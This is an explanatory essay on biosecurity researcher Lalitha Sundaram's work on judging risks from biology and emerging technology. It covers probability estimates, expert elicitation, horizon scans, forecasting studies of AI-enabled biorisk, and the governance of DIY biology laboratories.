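# Lalitha Sundaram on assessing risks from biology and emerging technology

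## Who Sundaram is, and what probability estimates leave out

Lalitha Sundaram is a biosecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies how scientists and governments judge and try to govern risks from biology and new technology. For her Cambridge doctorate, she used gene sequencing and computational methods to study what happens inside host cells when the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* infects them. She then joined the Arsenic Biosensor Collaboration, a Cambridge and Edinburgh project that used engineered bacteria to detect arsenic in water. She worked on the strategy for getting the device from the lab into the field, which meant working through different countries' regulations. She then held a fellowship at King's College London on emerging biotechnologies for global health.

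She is now an Assistant Research Professor at two Cambridge centres, the Centre for Pandemic Risk Management and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Centre for Science and Policy's profile, *Dr Lalitha Sundaram*, describes her subject as risks, "real or perceived", around emerging biotechnologies, and her current projects include pandemic exercises and the overlap between biosecurity and AI. In September 2023 ministers appointed her to the new UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, now called the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. According to the University of Cambridge, the council's first task was to support work on governing DNA-based technology. In October 2023 she began a part-time secondment to the Foreign Office's Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit.

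Sundaram has not published a general theory of risk assessment. Her views are spread across papers, reports and submissions, many of them co-written. CSER's list of her work includes a 2020 survey of emerging issues in bioengineering with 36 authors, so a given sentence in it can't be assumed to be hers. Other pieces have a single co-author, such as *Extreme Risk and the Culture of Science* (2024), a book chapter with Adrian Currie. The main text on probability is *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a review she wrote with Lara Mani, a CSER colleague who works on volcanic risk, for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. Much of the review reports other scholars' arguments, and Sundaram and Mani show their own position mostly through what they choose to criticise.

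Biosafety means measures that prevent accidental exposure to biological material or its accidental release. Biosecurity means measures that prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological material and knowledge. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a virus, and a vulnerability is a weakness in society that lets it do so, such as a hospital system with no spare beds. Sundaram and Mani adopt a definition of existential risk that covers human extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. They use "global catastrophic risk" to mean the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, or a change in humanity's course, with recovery still possible.

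In 2017, Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues defined a global catastrophic biological risk as the risk of a biological event so severe that governments and the private sector together could not control it. Their definition doesn't specify a number of deaths. Sundaram and Mani prefer it to crude percentages but think it focuses too much on sudden events, since researchers at CSER have also asked whether a transmissible chronic disease could do comparable damage slowly.

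### A nearly empty record

People usually estimate a probability by counting how often something has happened, but there are very few catastrophic pandemics to count. Sundaram and Mani compare the outbreaks people remember with the common threshold of 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today. Covid-19 killed 7 million people by the recorded figures and perhaps 20 million by the upper estimates. The 1918 influenza, at its highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed 5.4% of the people then alive, about half the threshold.

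The Black Death does qualify. The review puts its toll at more than half the world's population, though historians usually give a figure that high only for Europe. The only other candidate in the review is a late Pleistocene population collapse that some researchers link to the eruption of Mount Toba in Indonesia and others dispute.

The number of global catastrophes in the historical record depends on the threshold used to define them, and Sundaram and Mani call the usual thresholds arbitrary. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early book on the subject, wrote of a catastrophe causing 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. The 1918 influenza easily meets that threshold, and so does Covid-19 on the higher estimates. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues set a stricter threshold, a loss of at least 25% of the world's population, to distinguish catastrophes without historical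 precedent. A stricter definition isolates the events people fear most, but it also excludes data that might have helped to estimate their probability. There is no known case of a deliberately engineered pandemic at any threshold.

### Ord's numbers and the objections to them

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord nevertheless put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 6. His highest estimate for a single risk was 1 in 10, for AI that does not share human aims. He put engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30 each. He gave natural pandemics only about 1 in 10,000, so nearly all of the pandemic risk in his table comes from engineered pandemics, which have no track record.

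Sundaram and Mani criticize these figures fairly gently. They grant that the numbers convey scale and help distinguish one risk from another, and they note that Ord stresses how uncertain the numbers are. They also cite Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who objects that the figures are subjective and do not take enough account of the evidence, including evidence in Ord's own book. Baum's *Book Review* (2022) faults Ord's quantitative risk analysis but calls the book as a whole an excellent contribution.

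Calling these estimates subjective does not settle much, because every probability is a degree of belief when there are no frequencies to count. A bigger concern is how much an estimate depends on the attitude of the person making it. In a review of *The Precipice*, Theron Pummer (2020) observed that a more sceptical way of handling unprecedented events could give 1 in 1,000 for the century, where Ord gives 1 in 6. The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold without any new fact about viruses or machines.

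Sundaram and Mani's own objection is that Ord does not explain how a pandemic "might actually, mechanistically, cause human extinction", including what the pathogen would have to be like and which institutions would have to fail. They add that a table of probabilities is not meant to explain this, so they are criticizing the estimate as incomplete.

In Ord's defence, he defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a collapse without recovery, so the lack of a route to literal extinction does not refute his estimate of 1 in 30. He also gives causal reasons for his worry. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written about four years after the book, he argued that very few people want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but that cheaper techniques and language models increase the number who could, and so the chance that one of them would. This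 explains how an attack might begin, but the objection still holds for how an outbreak would permanently bring down civilisation.

### Do the volcano figures describe the same event?

Critics of speculative probabilities often suspect them of exaggeration. Sundaram and Mani raise the opposite danger, that a low figure can make governments neglect a hazard. Their example is volcanic. They cite Cassidy and Mani (2022), in *Huge volcanic eruptions*, for a risk of civilisation-threatening eruptions as high as 1 in 6 this century, against Ord's 1 in 10,000. (Mani is thus a co-author of both the review and the article it relies on.)

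The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them, a factor of more than 1,600, doesn't show that Ord was wrong. According to the University of Cambridge release on the article, 1 in 6 is the chance of a magnitude-seven eruption in the next hundred years. Traces of sulphur in ice cores indicate that such an eruption happens about once every 625 years, and 100 divided by 625 is 0.16, or about 1 in 6. Ord's figure is the chance that an eruption causes an existential catastrophe. The last magnitude-seven eruption, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally, cooled the world by about a degree and brought famine and epidemics, but civilisation survived.

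Both numbers could therefore be right. With a 1 in 6 chance of the eruption, Ord's figure would be correct if about one in 1,700 such eruptions ended in existential catastrophe. Cassidy and Mani, writing elsewhere about the same estimate, left Ord's number unchanged because nobody had yet worked out how an eruption would lead to the collapse of civilisation.

A list that ranks hazards by their chance of ending humanity's prospects will put large eruptions near the bottom, and a government that used it to plan spending would neglect an event with a 1 in 6 chance of causing global hardship. The example supports this point, but it does not show that Ord underestimated anything. The government could also neglect pandemics that kill tens of millions without threatening humanity's long-term potential. Cassidy made what seems the better argument in a comment on an online essay, *Supervolcanoes tail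 risk has been exaggerated*. He wrote that past collapses rarely had one cause, and that vulnerability, people's reactions and compounding troubles such as war and inequality mattered more than the size of the eruption.

### Hazards, vulnerabilities and pathways

Sundaram and Mani start from the standard formula of disaster research, in which risk is hazard multiplied by vulnerability, so a moderate hazard can ruin a fragile society while a severe one may do limited damage to a prepared one. They also point to a third component, exposure, meaning how and why people come to be in harm's way. Research on existential risk long concentrated on the hazard and the final outcome. Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the field more harshly in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that its most influential approach ignored what risk analysts elsewhere had learned and that its definitions concealed moral assumptions.

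The most practical framework in the review is one that Shahar Avin and colleagues published in 2018. It classifies catastrophes by the critical system they damage, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or mitigate them. In their example, a large asteroid causes a global catastrophe only if nobody can deflect it, the dust from the impact spreads over a large area, and the loss of sunlight disrupts food production. Each of these conditions is a place to intervene. Better telescopes and deflection missions address the first. Food that people can produce without much sunlight addresses the last, and would also help after a volcanic eruption.

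The same analysis applies to a pandemic. Travel spreads the infection. Hospitals fail first, and perhaps food and power supply later if too many workers are ill or afraid. Surveillance or vaccines come too late. An analyst can then ask at what point the outbreak would go from a disaster to something beyond control, and what evidence suggests it would get that far. Sundaram later worked on a more elaborate model with Constantin Arnscheidt and others (2025). It adds amplification, in which damage grows as hazards and vulnerabilities interact, and latent risk, which becomes active only under certain future conditions, such as the aftermath of another catastrophe.

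This approach can pick up facts about vulnerability and response to Covid-19 that a figure such as 1 in 30 leaves out. The International Health Regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks and build basic capacity to deal with them, but Sundaram and Mani point out that nobody enforces the duty to build capacity, and that many countries applied the rules only in part. Governments then acted more or less independently of one another. Individual airlines stopped flying to some places, which closed borders in practice regardless of official policy. Such weaknesses are also hard to regulate. Sundaram and Mani draw on a mapping of global governance by Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, who found that international rules mostly address particular hazards, often inadequately, and cover the underlying drivers and vulnerabilities even less well.

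The drawback of this approach is that a well-drawn pathway shows where to intervene but not how much good that would do. A vivid sequence of failures can also seem likelier than it is simply because someone has written it down. A finance ministry dividing one budget between pandemics, volcanoes and floods needs some idea of their relative likelihood. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), which Sundaram co-wrote, lists which risks to prioritise as its first question and gives no definitive answer.

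### What happens when the steps get numbers

One way to estimate the risk is to give every step on the pathway a probability and multiply them. The following example, which is not Sundaram's, shows how errors in those probabilities affect the result. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and an analyst gives each a 10% chance once the previous ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000.

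If each estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of three, the margin Ord allowed for the figures in his table, the product could be wrong by up to a factor of 243 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3) in either direction. It rises to about 1 in 410 if every step really has a 30% chance, and falls to about 1 in 24 million if every step has a 3.3% chance.

This is the worst case, because all five errors have to point the same way. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is closer to a factor of 12 (three to the power of the square root of five). But independence is unlikely, because an analyst who overrates the skill of attackers will probably do so at several steps. A single overall guess is no safer, because it involves the same uncertainty about the same steps, and other people can't tell which step they disagree with.

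### The case for estimating anyway

The best argument for numerical estimates is a worked example, such as *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. AI companies test whether their models could help someone misuse biology. The test scores don't directly measure how many people might die, so Righetti set out to estimate that from them. The paper covers a narrow scenario in which an individual, or a group of at most five, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

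The model has six inputs. The first two are the number of people at three levels of scientific training and the share of each group with the technical ability to make a virus. The next two are the share whom the authorities would catch or stop and the tiny fraction who would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, about 20%, and the deaths that would follow, with a central value of 2.5 million. Righetti based the values on past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. A test result affects the second input. Righetti asks what would change if a controlled trial found that an AI system raised the share of science and engineering graduates with the necessary ability by ten percentage points, and if the system could also help with planning.

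Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates with 90% ranges in brackets, assuming nobody adds further safeguards.

| | Without the AI capability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
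| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The top of Righetti's range for deaths without the AI capability is about 240 times the bottom, and the top of the reviewers' range is 680 times the bottom. The central values are fairly close, but the reviewers were responding to a report that already contained an answer, which may have pulled them towards it. Righetti says that any single assessment of this kind depends on subjective judgement, and that specialists on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

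Still, the estimates allow a comparison that a description of the pathway could not. Both columns use the same figures for the chance that an attack takes off and the number of deaths that follow, so if Righetti has these wrong, the ratio between the columns hardly changes. Even someone quite unsure how large the danger is can therefore have better grounds for saying that this capability would multiply it several times over, by about seven on Righetti's figures for deaths and about four on the reviewers'. A company needs that comparison when it decides whether a model requires more safeguards.

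Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at roughly 100 billion dollars, and concludes that the capability would meet the level of "severe harm" in the safety framework of OpenAI, one of the companies that run such tests. The reviewers' central figures imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or half that sum at the same value per death. A factor of two therefore determines whether the capability meets this fixed threshold, while the model's outputs range over a factor of several hundred.

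Righetti's model is itself a pathway, so the contrast between numbers and mechanisms is less sharp than the dispute over Ord suggests. A critic can dispute one of its six inputs and accept the others. But four of the inputs describe the attackers and what might stop them, which leaves only two to cover everything that happens after a release. The number of deaths ranges from 100,000 to 10 million, and even the upper end is close to 0.1% of humanity, far below the 10% threshold. That range has to account for how quickly health authorities notice an outbreak, whether hospitals cope and whether governments cooperate. Narrowing it would take the study of vulnerabilities that Sundaram and Mani recommend.

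## Expert elicitation, horizon scans and tabletop exercises

Most of the inputs to a model such as Righetti's are judgements, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst collects them. In March 2022, Sundaram co-wrote proposals on how to do this in a submission to the UK Cabinet Office, which was taking evidence for its biological security strategy. Tom Hobson of CSER led the eleven-author submission, and the other ten authors contributed equally, so a reader can't tell which proposals were Sundaram's.

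Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022), in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*, argued that governments tend to gather evidence on new technology only after something has happened. They wanted regular expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine the judgements of several experts. The experts should come from varied backgrounds, and a "red team", which challenges the group or thinks like an adversary, could widen the range of scenarios. They also wanted a new national coordinating body to run regular horizon scans, in which experts propose, score and discuss emerging issues to find those that deserve early attention.

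They think assessment should begin at the earliest stage of developing a technology and continue throughout its life. For example, cloud laboratories carry out experiments for customers over the internet. Their equipment may be ordinary, and a single check on it would miss that the business model separates the people doing the work from the people who know its purpose.

Some of the authors had developed or run these methods, and they reported 26 horizon scans by that date. They wrote that they "believe" the methods substantially improve risk assessment, but this is an endorsement by people who use the methods, so evidence for the claim has to come from elsewhere.

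### The IDEA protocol

Many of these exercises use a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions, and refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend a group of about 10 to 20 people and describe the steps as follows.

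1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies in the range. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. Nobody has to agree.
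3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst averages the second set of answers.

Before comparing experts' ranges, the analyst converts them to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10, and she is 60% sure the true value is between 7 and 16. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60. The distance below grows from 3 to 4 and the distance above from 6 to 8, so the new range is 6 to 18.

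In this invented example, five experts estimate how many of a country's 100 high-security laboratories will report an accidental exposure next year. The table gives their best guesses, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (2 to 10) | 6 (3 to 12) |
| B | 8 (4 to 15) | 8 (4 to 15) |
| C | 10 (6 to 18) | 10 (6 to 18) |
| D | 12 (8 to 22) | 12 (8 to 22) |
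| E | 65 (40 to 85) | 14 (9 to 28) |
| Average | 20 (12 to 30) | 10 (6 to 19) |

In discussion, the group discovers that E counted every minor spill, while the others counted only incidents in which a worker needed medical checks. E lowers their estimate. A learns from E that reporting rules have become stricter and raises theirs slightly. The average halves, although the other three estimates don't change. The median was 10 throughout, so much of the benefit here comes from correcting an average that one answer had distorted.

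Hemming and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. All but one put it at 0.5 or lower, but the outlier pulled the first average up to 10.16. After discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test, reported in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, with 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 participants at random into eight groups and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The groups' pooled answers almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence for the procedure on questions that monitoring programmes can answer fairly soon, but nobody can score a forecast of an engineered pandemic in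 the same way.

The research on IDEA also supports inviting varied experts, because age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well. The best guide is a person's record on closely related questions, which organisers rarely have.

### Twenty issues and eighty questions

Sundaram co-authored two large exercises of this type, both led by Luke Kemp. The first, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues), gathered 83 issues from 38 participants on six continents. Participants scored each issue from 0 to 1,000 for a mixture of plausibility, novelty and impact. Because some people score more generously than others, the organisers converted each score into its distance from the participant's average, relative to how widely that participant's scores varied. The 41 issues with the highest average adjusted scores went forward to a workshop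 in Cambridge in October 2019.

Twenty-five of the participants attended. At least two "cynics" had researched each issue beforehand, and the person who had proposed it had to stay silent until three others had spoken. Participants discussed each issue for about ten minutes, then scored it again anonymously. Eleven of the final 20 had been outside the top 20 in the first round, which shows that discussion changed people's minds. The organisers took this as a sign that deliberation was effective, but it doesn't show that the second scores were better.

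The organisers also secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Four of their proposals reached the final list, so two people out of 38 supplied a fifth of it. That suggests groups leave out unusual ideas because no one has permission to raise them.

The final list includes both dangers and opportunities. Its issues for the next five years include cloud laboratories and crops for a changing climate. Agricultural gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, are listed for the next five to ten years, and malicious use of advanced neurochemistry is listed as more than ten years away.

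Inclusion on the list is a poor guide to how likely harm is, because the single score combines plausibility with novelty and impact. A probable but modest development and an improbable disaster could both score 800, and a grave danger would lose marks for being well known. Kemp and colleagues considered separate scores and ranges of uncertainty, but rejected both, partly because experts judge their own uncertainty badly. They therefore left out the part of IDEA that records how unsure people are. They also did not rank the final 20, to avoid "a false sense of forecasting precision".

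The list also depends on who takes part. It differed substantially from the list a similar scan produced in 2017, and half the participants were new. A wider definition of bioengineering and three more years of research explain some of the change. Most participants still came from rich countries, and few came from industry or government.

The second exercise, *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021), was meant to produce a research agenda to accompany the government's 2018 strategy. Sundaram sat on the six-person panel that chose the topics and participants. The panel invited 59 experts, and the 41 who accepted consulted another 168 people. Together they produced 450 questions, each of which had to be answerable by research without relying on a value judgement.

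Thirty-two participants voted for the best tenth of the questions in the fields they knew. At a workshop in July 2019, 35 people sorted the remaining questions into gold, silver and bronze. Unlike participants in an IDEA exercise, they sought consensus in small groups, and they used majority votes only in the final session. In that session they demoted 11 gold questions and promoted 11 others, leaving 80.

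One of the 80 questions is what tacit knowledge means for misuse. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and from others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Another question is how the public's view of biological risks compares with the experts' view. A third is how successful horizon scanning has been at predicting and managing invasive species, so the participants regarded the record of one of their favoured methods as an open question.

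No specialist in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance took part, and the exercise had no devil's advocates. Kemp and colleagues were still confident that a comparably diverse group would get similar results. They didn't test this, and the change between the two bioengineering scans is a reason to doubt it.

### Imagination in tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which officials or experts work through an invented crisis. At a Cambridge conference in June 2025, Sundaram described a study, then under way, of more than 50 pandemic exercises. According to the conference report by Abdulwahab Alshallal, early findings suggested that the scenarios often concern human or animal-borne pandemics and tend to copy recent crises. This could leave governments badly prepared for anything new. She called for more imaginative scenarios and better evaluation of what the exercises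 achieve.

Asking people to imagine threats risks threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or easier to bring about than the evidence supports. News coverage of the horizon scan shows how this can happen. In the article *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021), Kemp said the future could include "brain-altering bioweapons", and that many such possibilities might seem like science fiction but were not. The article does not mention that the scan had put malicious neurochemistry at least a decade away and had given no probability for it.

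An exercise could present an unfamiliar scenario without a deadlier pathogen by keeping a known disease and changing the society around it. Sundaram's talk points towards this approach. She used "engineered pandemics" to mean outbreaks that human actions make worse, deliberately or by accident, and gave the emergence of HIV in colonial Kinshasa as an example. (The phrase could mislead, since most listeners will think of a virus made in a laboratory.) Laurie Thraves of the Cabinet Office, on the same panel, mentioned a pandemic that coincides with severe cold weather, and someone suggested during the audience discussion that scenarios include public trust.

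Evaluation could also help if organisers checked which lessons depend on the most speculative part of the scenario. Suppose an exercise with an invented super-virus reveals that hospitals cannot share staff. That weakness would matter in an ordinary influenza season. But the value of stockpiling a drug against the invented virus depends on how plausible such a virus is, and the exercise provides no evidence of that.

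### How expert forecasts have fared

In 2004 and 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar asked 132 prominent security experts about the risk of attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and 85 replied. On average they gave a 19.7% chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths within five years, and 32.6% within ten. Answers to the ten-year question ranged from 0 to 100%. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judged the experts' predictive ability poor. They reported that no such attack had occurred since, and neither had any of the nuclear, chemical or radiological attacks covered by the survey.

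For biology alone the evidence is weaker than it looks, since a forecast of 32.6% leaves a 67% chance that nothing happens. Stronger evidence comes from combining it with the other ten-year averages, which were 29.2% for a nuclear attack, 30.5% for a chemical one and 39.8% for a radiological one. If the risks were independent, the chance of a decade without any of the four was about 20% (0.674 × 0.708 × 0.695 × 0.602). The experts could have been unlucky, but they were more likely too pessimistic.

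Lugar's survey had almost none of the safeguards in IDEA. It didn't ask for ranges, and the experts didn't discuss and revise their answers. An unusual number of answers fell between 50% and 59%, which may mean that many people wrote 50% because they had no idea. Lugar warned that this was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it, and 105 of them used it uncritically. Only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Asking for ranges and reasons would have exposed the disagreement, but the experts would still have had no record of past attacks to learn from.

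The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was run far more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters make forecasts, argue in teams and revise. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that biorisk experts gave a median estimate of 1.01% for the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.012%, about 84 times lower. The experts' figure is roughly a third of Ord's for engineered pandemics, although Ord was estimating a broader outcome.

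Neither number is very reliable. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions. The organisers also kept the extinction questions out of the team discussions, fearing that participants would write down dangerous ideas, so the teams did not discuss the question with the greatest disagreement, even though the discussions were meant to resolve disagreements. Oddly, the two groups gave fairly similar answers on particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and biological weapons. Either some people's overall estimates were inconsistent with their estimates for particular routes, or the experts had other routes in mind.

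*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute studied AI-related biosecurity risks in 2025. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the study's abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gain several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold before 2030, but by July 2025 the institute reported that it already had.

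The experts had underestimated the pace of progress on tests, but forecasters overestimated practical usefulness. The institute later asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial that tested whether language models helped participants with three core laboratory tasks. It published the comparison in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of participants with only the internet would succeed, and 7% did. For participants with language models as of mid-2025, the forecast was 27% and the result was 5%. Superforecasters' predictions were closer to the results than those of specialists in biosecurity or virology.

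One explanation is that many forecasters assumed a model that does well on written questions would also help with lab work. IDEA is good at catching a misread question or a single wild answer, and private scoring stops a confident speaker from dominating the group. IDEA is much less effective against an assumption that nearly everyone shares, because the average contains the same error and discussion may make people surer of it. Devil's advocates help only if one of them thinks to question that assumption.

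One remedy is to check experts' accuracy on questions that will soon have answers. Hemming and colleagues suggest test questions, and Williams proposes forecasts of nearer events, such as how many DNA synthesis companies will screen their orders or how often officials will detect an animal disease infecting people. A poor record would be a reason to give an expert's estimate of the chance of extinction less weight, although a good record wouldn't prove that the expert can estimate it.

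## DIY biology: checking a feared threat against practice

The forecasters who expected language models to help novices with laboratory work may have misjudged how hard that work is. One way to check such an assumption is to ask people who do the work. Sundaram did this for DIY biology, biological experiments done outside universities, institutes and companies, often in shared community laboratories. Her single-author article *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* (2021), in *EMBO Reports*, is her fullest treatment of hype about a biological threat.

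### The fear of garage pathogens

Critics fear that someone with cheap equipment and DNA bought online could make a dangerous pathogen, by accident or on purpose, with no institution watching. The Scientist's *DIYbio low risk high potential* quoted newspaper headlines such as "Amateurs Are New Fear in Creating Mutant Virus" and argued that critics overestimated what amateurs could do. A blog post from the publisher PLOS quotes the geneticist George Church as saying that "anyone who does synthetic biology should be under surveillance" and that anyone doing it without a licence should be suspect.

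The PLOS post illustrates the danger with the reconstruction of horsepox virus from commercially available DNA. But professional virologists at a Canadian university did that work, so it shows what a trained team can do in a well-equipped laboratory. Using it as evidence about amateurs is a form of threat inflation. A frightening claim can still be accurate, and comparing it with what amateurs actually manage to do is the way to check. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) had already made that comparison. It found that people doing the more sophisticated work in community laboratories tended to be trained biologists, and that amateurs struggled even with rudimentary experiments, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

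Loose terms make it harder to compare the feared threat with practice. In the article's opening, Sundaram lists "bio-hacking", "garage biotechnology", "citizen science" and even "transhumanism" among the words people use for DIY biology. Some writers also treat it as the same thing as synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms. The same label can then cover a schoolchild extracting DNA from a strawberry and a man injecting himself with a home-made gene therapy, and people can use a story about the man to argue for regulating what the child does.

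Sundaram then asks whether something unregulated must be unsafe, and whether regulatory oversight necessarily makes practice safer. She advises policymakers to treat DIY laboratories as a legitimate part of science and to pay attention to the norms of the people who use them.

### What Sundaram found in the laboratories

Sundaram (2023) summarises her evidence in a later book chapter, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*. The evidence comes from laboratories' websites, their internal codes and interviews with members. In the chapter, she doesn't say how many people she interviewed or how she chose them.

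She starts with the law, writing that all DIY laboratories come under their own country's biosafety and biosecurity rules. Germany's rules are strict. Kolodziejczyk and Malone (2018) note that since 1990 German law has barred genetic engineering outside licensed facilities, punishable by fines or prison. The United States is looser. Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, point out that DIY projects rarely receive federal money or take place in federally funded institutions, so no one systematically oversees their ethical standards. DIY biology is therefore regulated, but the amount of regulation varies a good deal more than Sundaram's sentence suggests.

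The laboratories also have their own rules. Several display a DIY biology code of ethics on their websites, and many make it a condition of membership. The European draft of 2011, which the Biochemical Society reprinted, requires peaceful purposes and accountability, but its only instruction on safety is "Adopt safe practices." Each laboratory's own code of practice provides the detail. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (2023) reproduces the code of BioCurious, a Californian laboratory. Members must submit every project to a safety group and declare reagents in advance, and they may not inject substances or take human samples. Most American community laboratories also restrict members to Biosafety Level 1, which covers work that poses no significant risk to health or the environment. At least one allows Level 2, where the hazards can be moderate.

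Sundaram's interviews add details that the documents leave out. Some laboratories interview and screen applicants. Some require people to work in pairs or groups, which makes it harder to do something reckless unnoticed. Members help run their laboratory, and a scandal would damage its reputation, so they have a strong incentive not only to behave responsibly "but to be seen to be doing so". That incentive also gives them a reason to describe themselves favourably to a visiting researcher.

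This evidence answers her first question fairly well by showing that a laboratory can have working safeguards that no regulator imposed. Her second question is harder. The chapter notes that pathogen researchers follow legal biosafety rules but appear to do little work on wider ethical questions, and that outsiders have usually raised the concerns about safety and security. But a field can neglect ethics and still have few accidents. Answering the question properly would require comparing accident rates in community and university laboratories, which the interview studies do not do.

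### Governance beyond formal rules

The chapter extends the argument to science as a whole. Sundaram defines governance as "how technologies are shaped and steered", which includes training, professional bodies, funding and research culture as well as law. Someone assessing a community laboratory by counting statutes and inspections would overlook its screening of members and so overestimate the risk.

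Sundaram gives some practical content to the broad definition of governance, which could otherwise become an excuse to call anything governance. She wants science degrees to include teaching on extreme risks, but she notes that doctoral students in the natural sciences depend on their supervisors for money, equipment and direction. A student who has learned to worry about an experiment may therefore be unable to refuse it. The teaching would achieve little unless universities backed such students.

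In the chapter, Sundaram mainly criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful, but not catastrophically so). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly by luck. He thinks the world is vulnerable because it lacks preventive policing and global governance, and because people's motives vary so widely. His remedies include delaying dangerous technologies, greatly strengthening surveillance and creating a global authority capable of decisive action. Sundaram acknowledges that he describes the drawbacks at length and doesn't claim such a system would be desirable overall.

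She objects that this leaves a choice between letting science run itself and controlling it from above. She rejects the first option, since no insurer could pay out after human extinction. But central control treats science as separate from society, and ignores the people who do it and what already influences them. She argues that fields and incentives differ too much for one system to govern them all. She adds that totalitarian governments have long justified surveillance as protection, and that fear of catastrophe could make people accept it without seeing what they were giving up.

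This is a good reply to anyone who proposes surveillance first, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is conditional. If a single person could destroy civilisation, a research culture that restrained nearly everyone would still fail. Most of Sundaram's levers work on people who study, publish or belong to a group. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether a black ball is within reach of individuals. Evidence about what amateurs can do bears on that more directly than either side's view of government.

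Sundaram also does not think that scientists always govern themselves well. The standard example of success is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Researchers had voluntarily paused some experiments beforehand, and as far as anyone knows they all kept to the pause. The conference matched containment levels to the estimated risk of each experiment, and its guidelines became the basis for much later regulation. But about 150 molecular biologists attended, with only a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Sundaram cites the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the participants had framed the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". She also says they may have been trying to head off stricter rules from outside.

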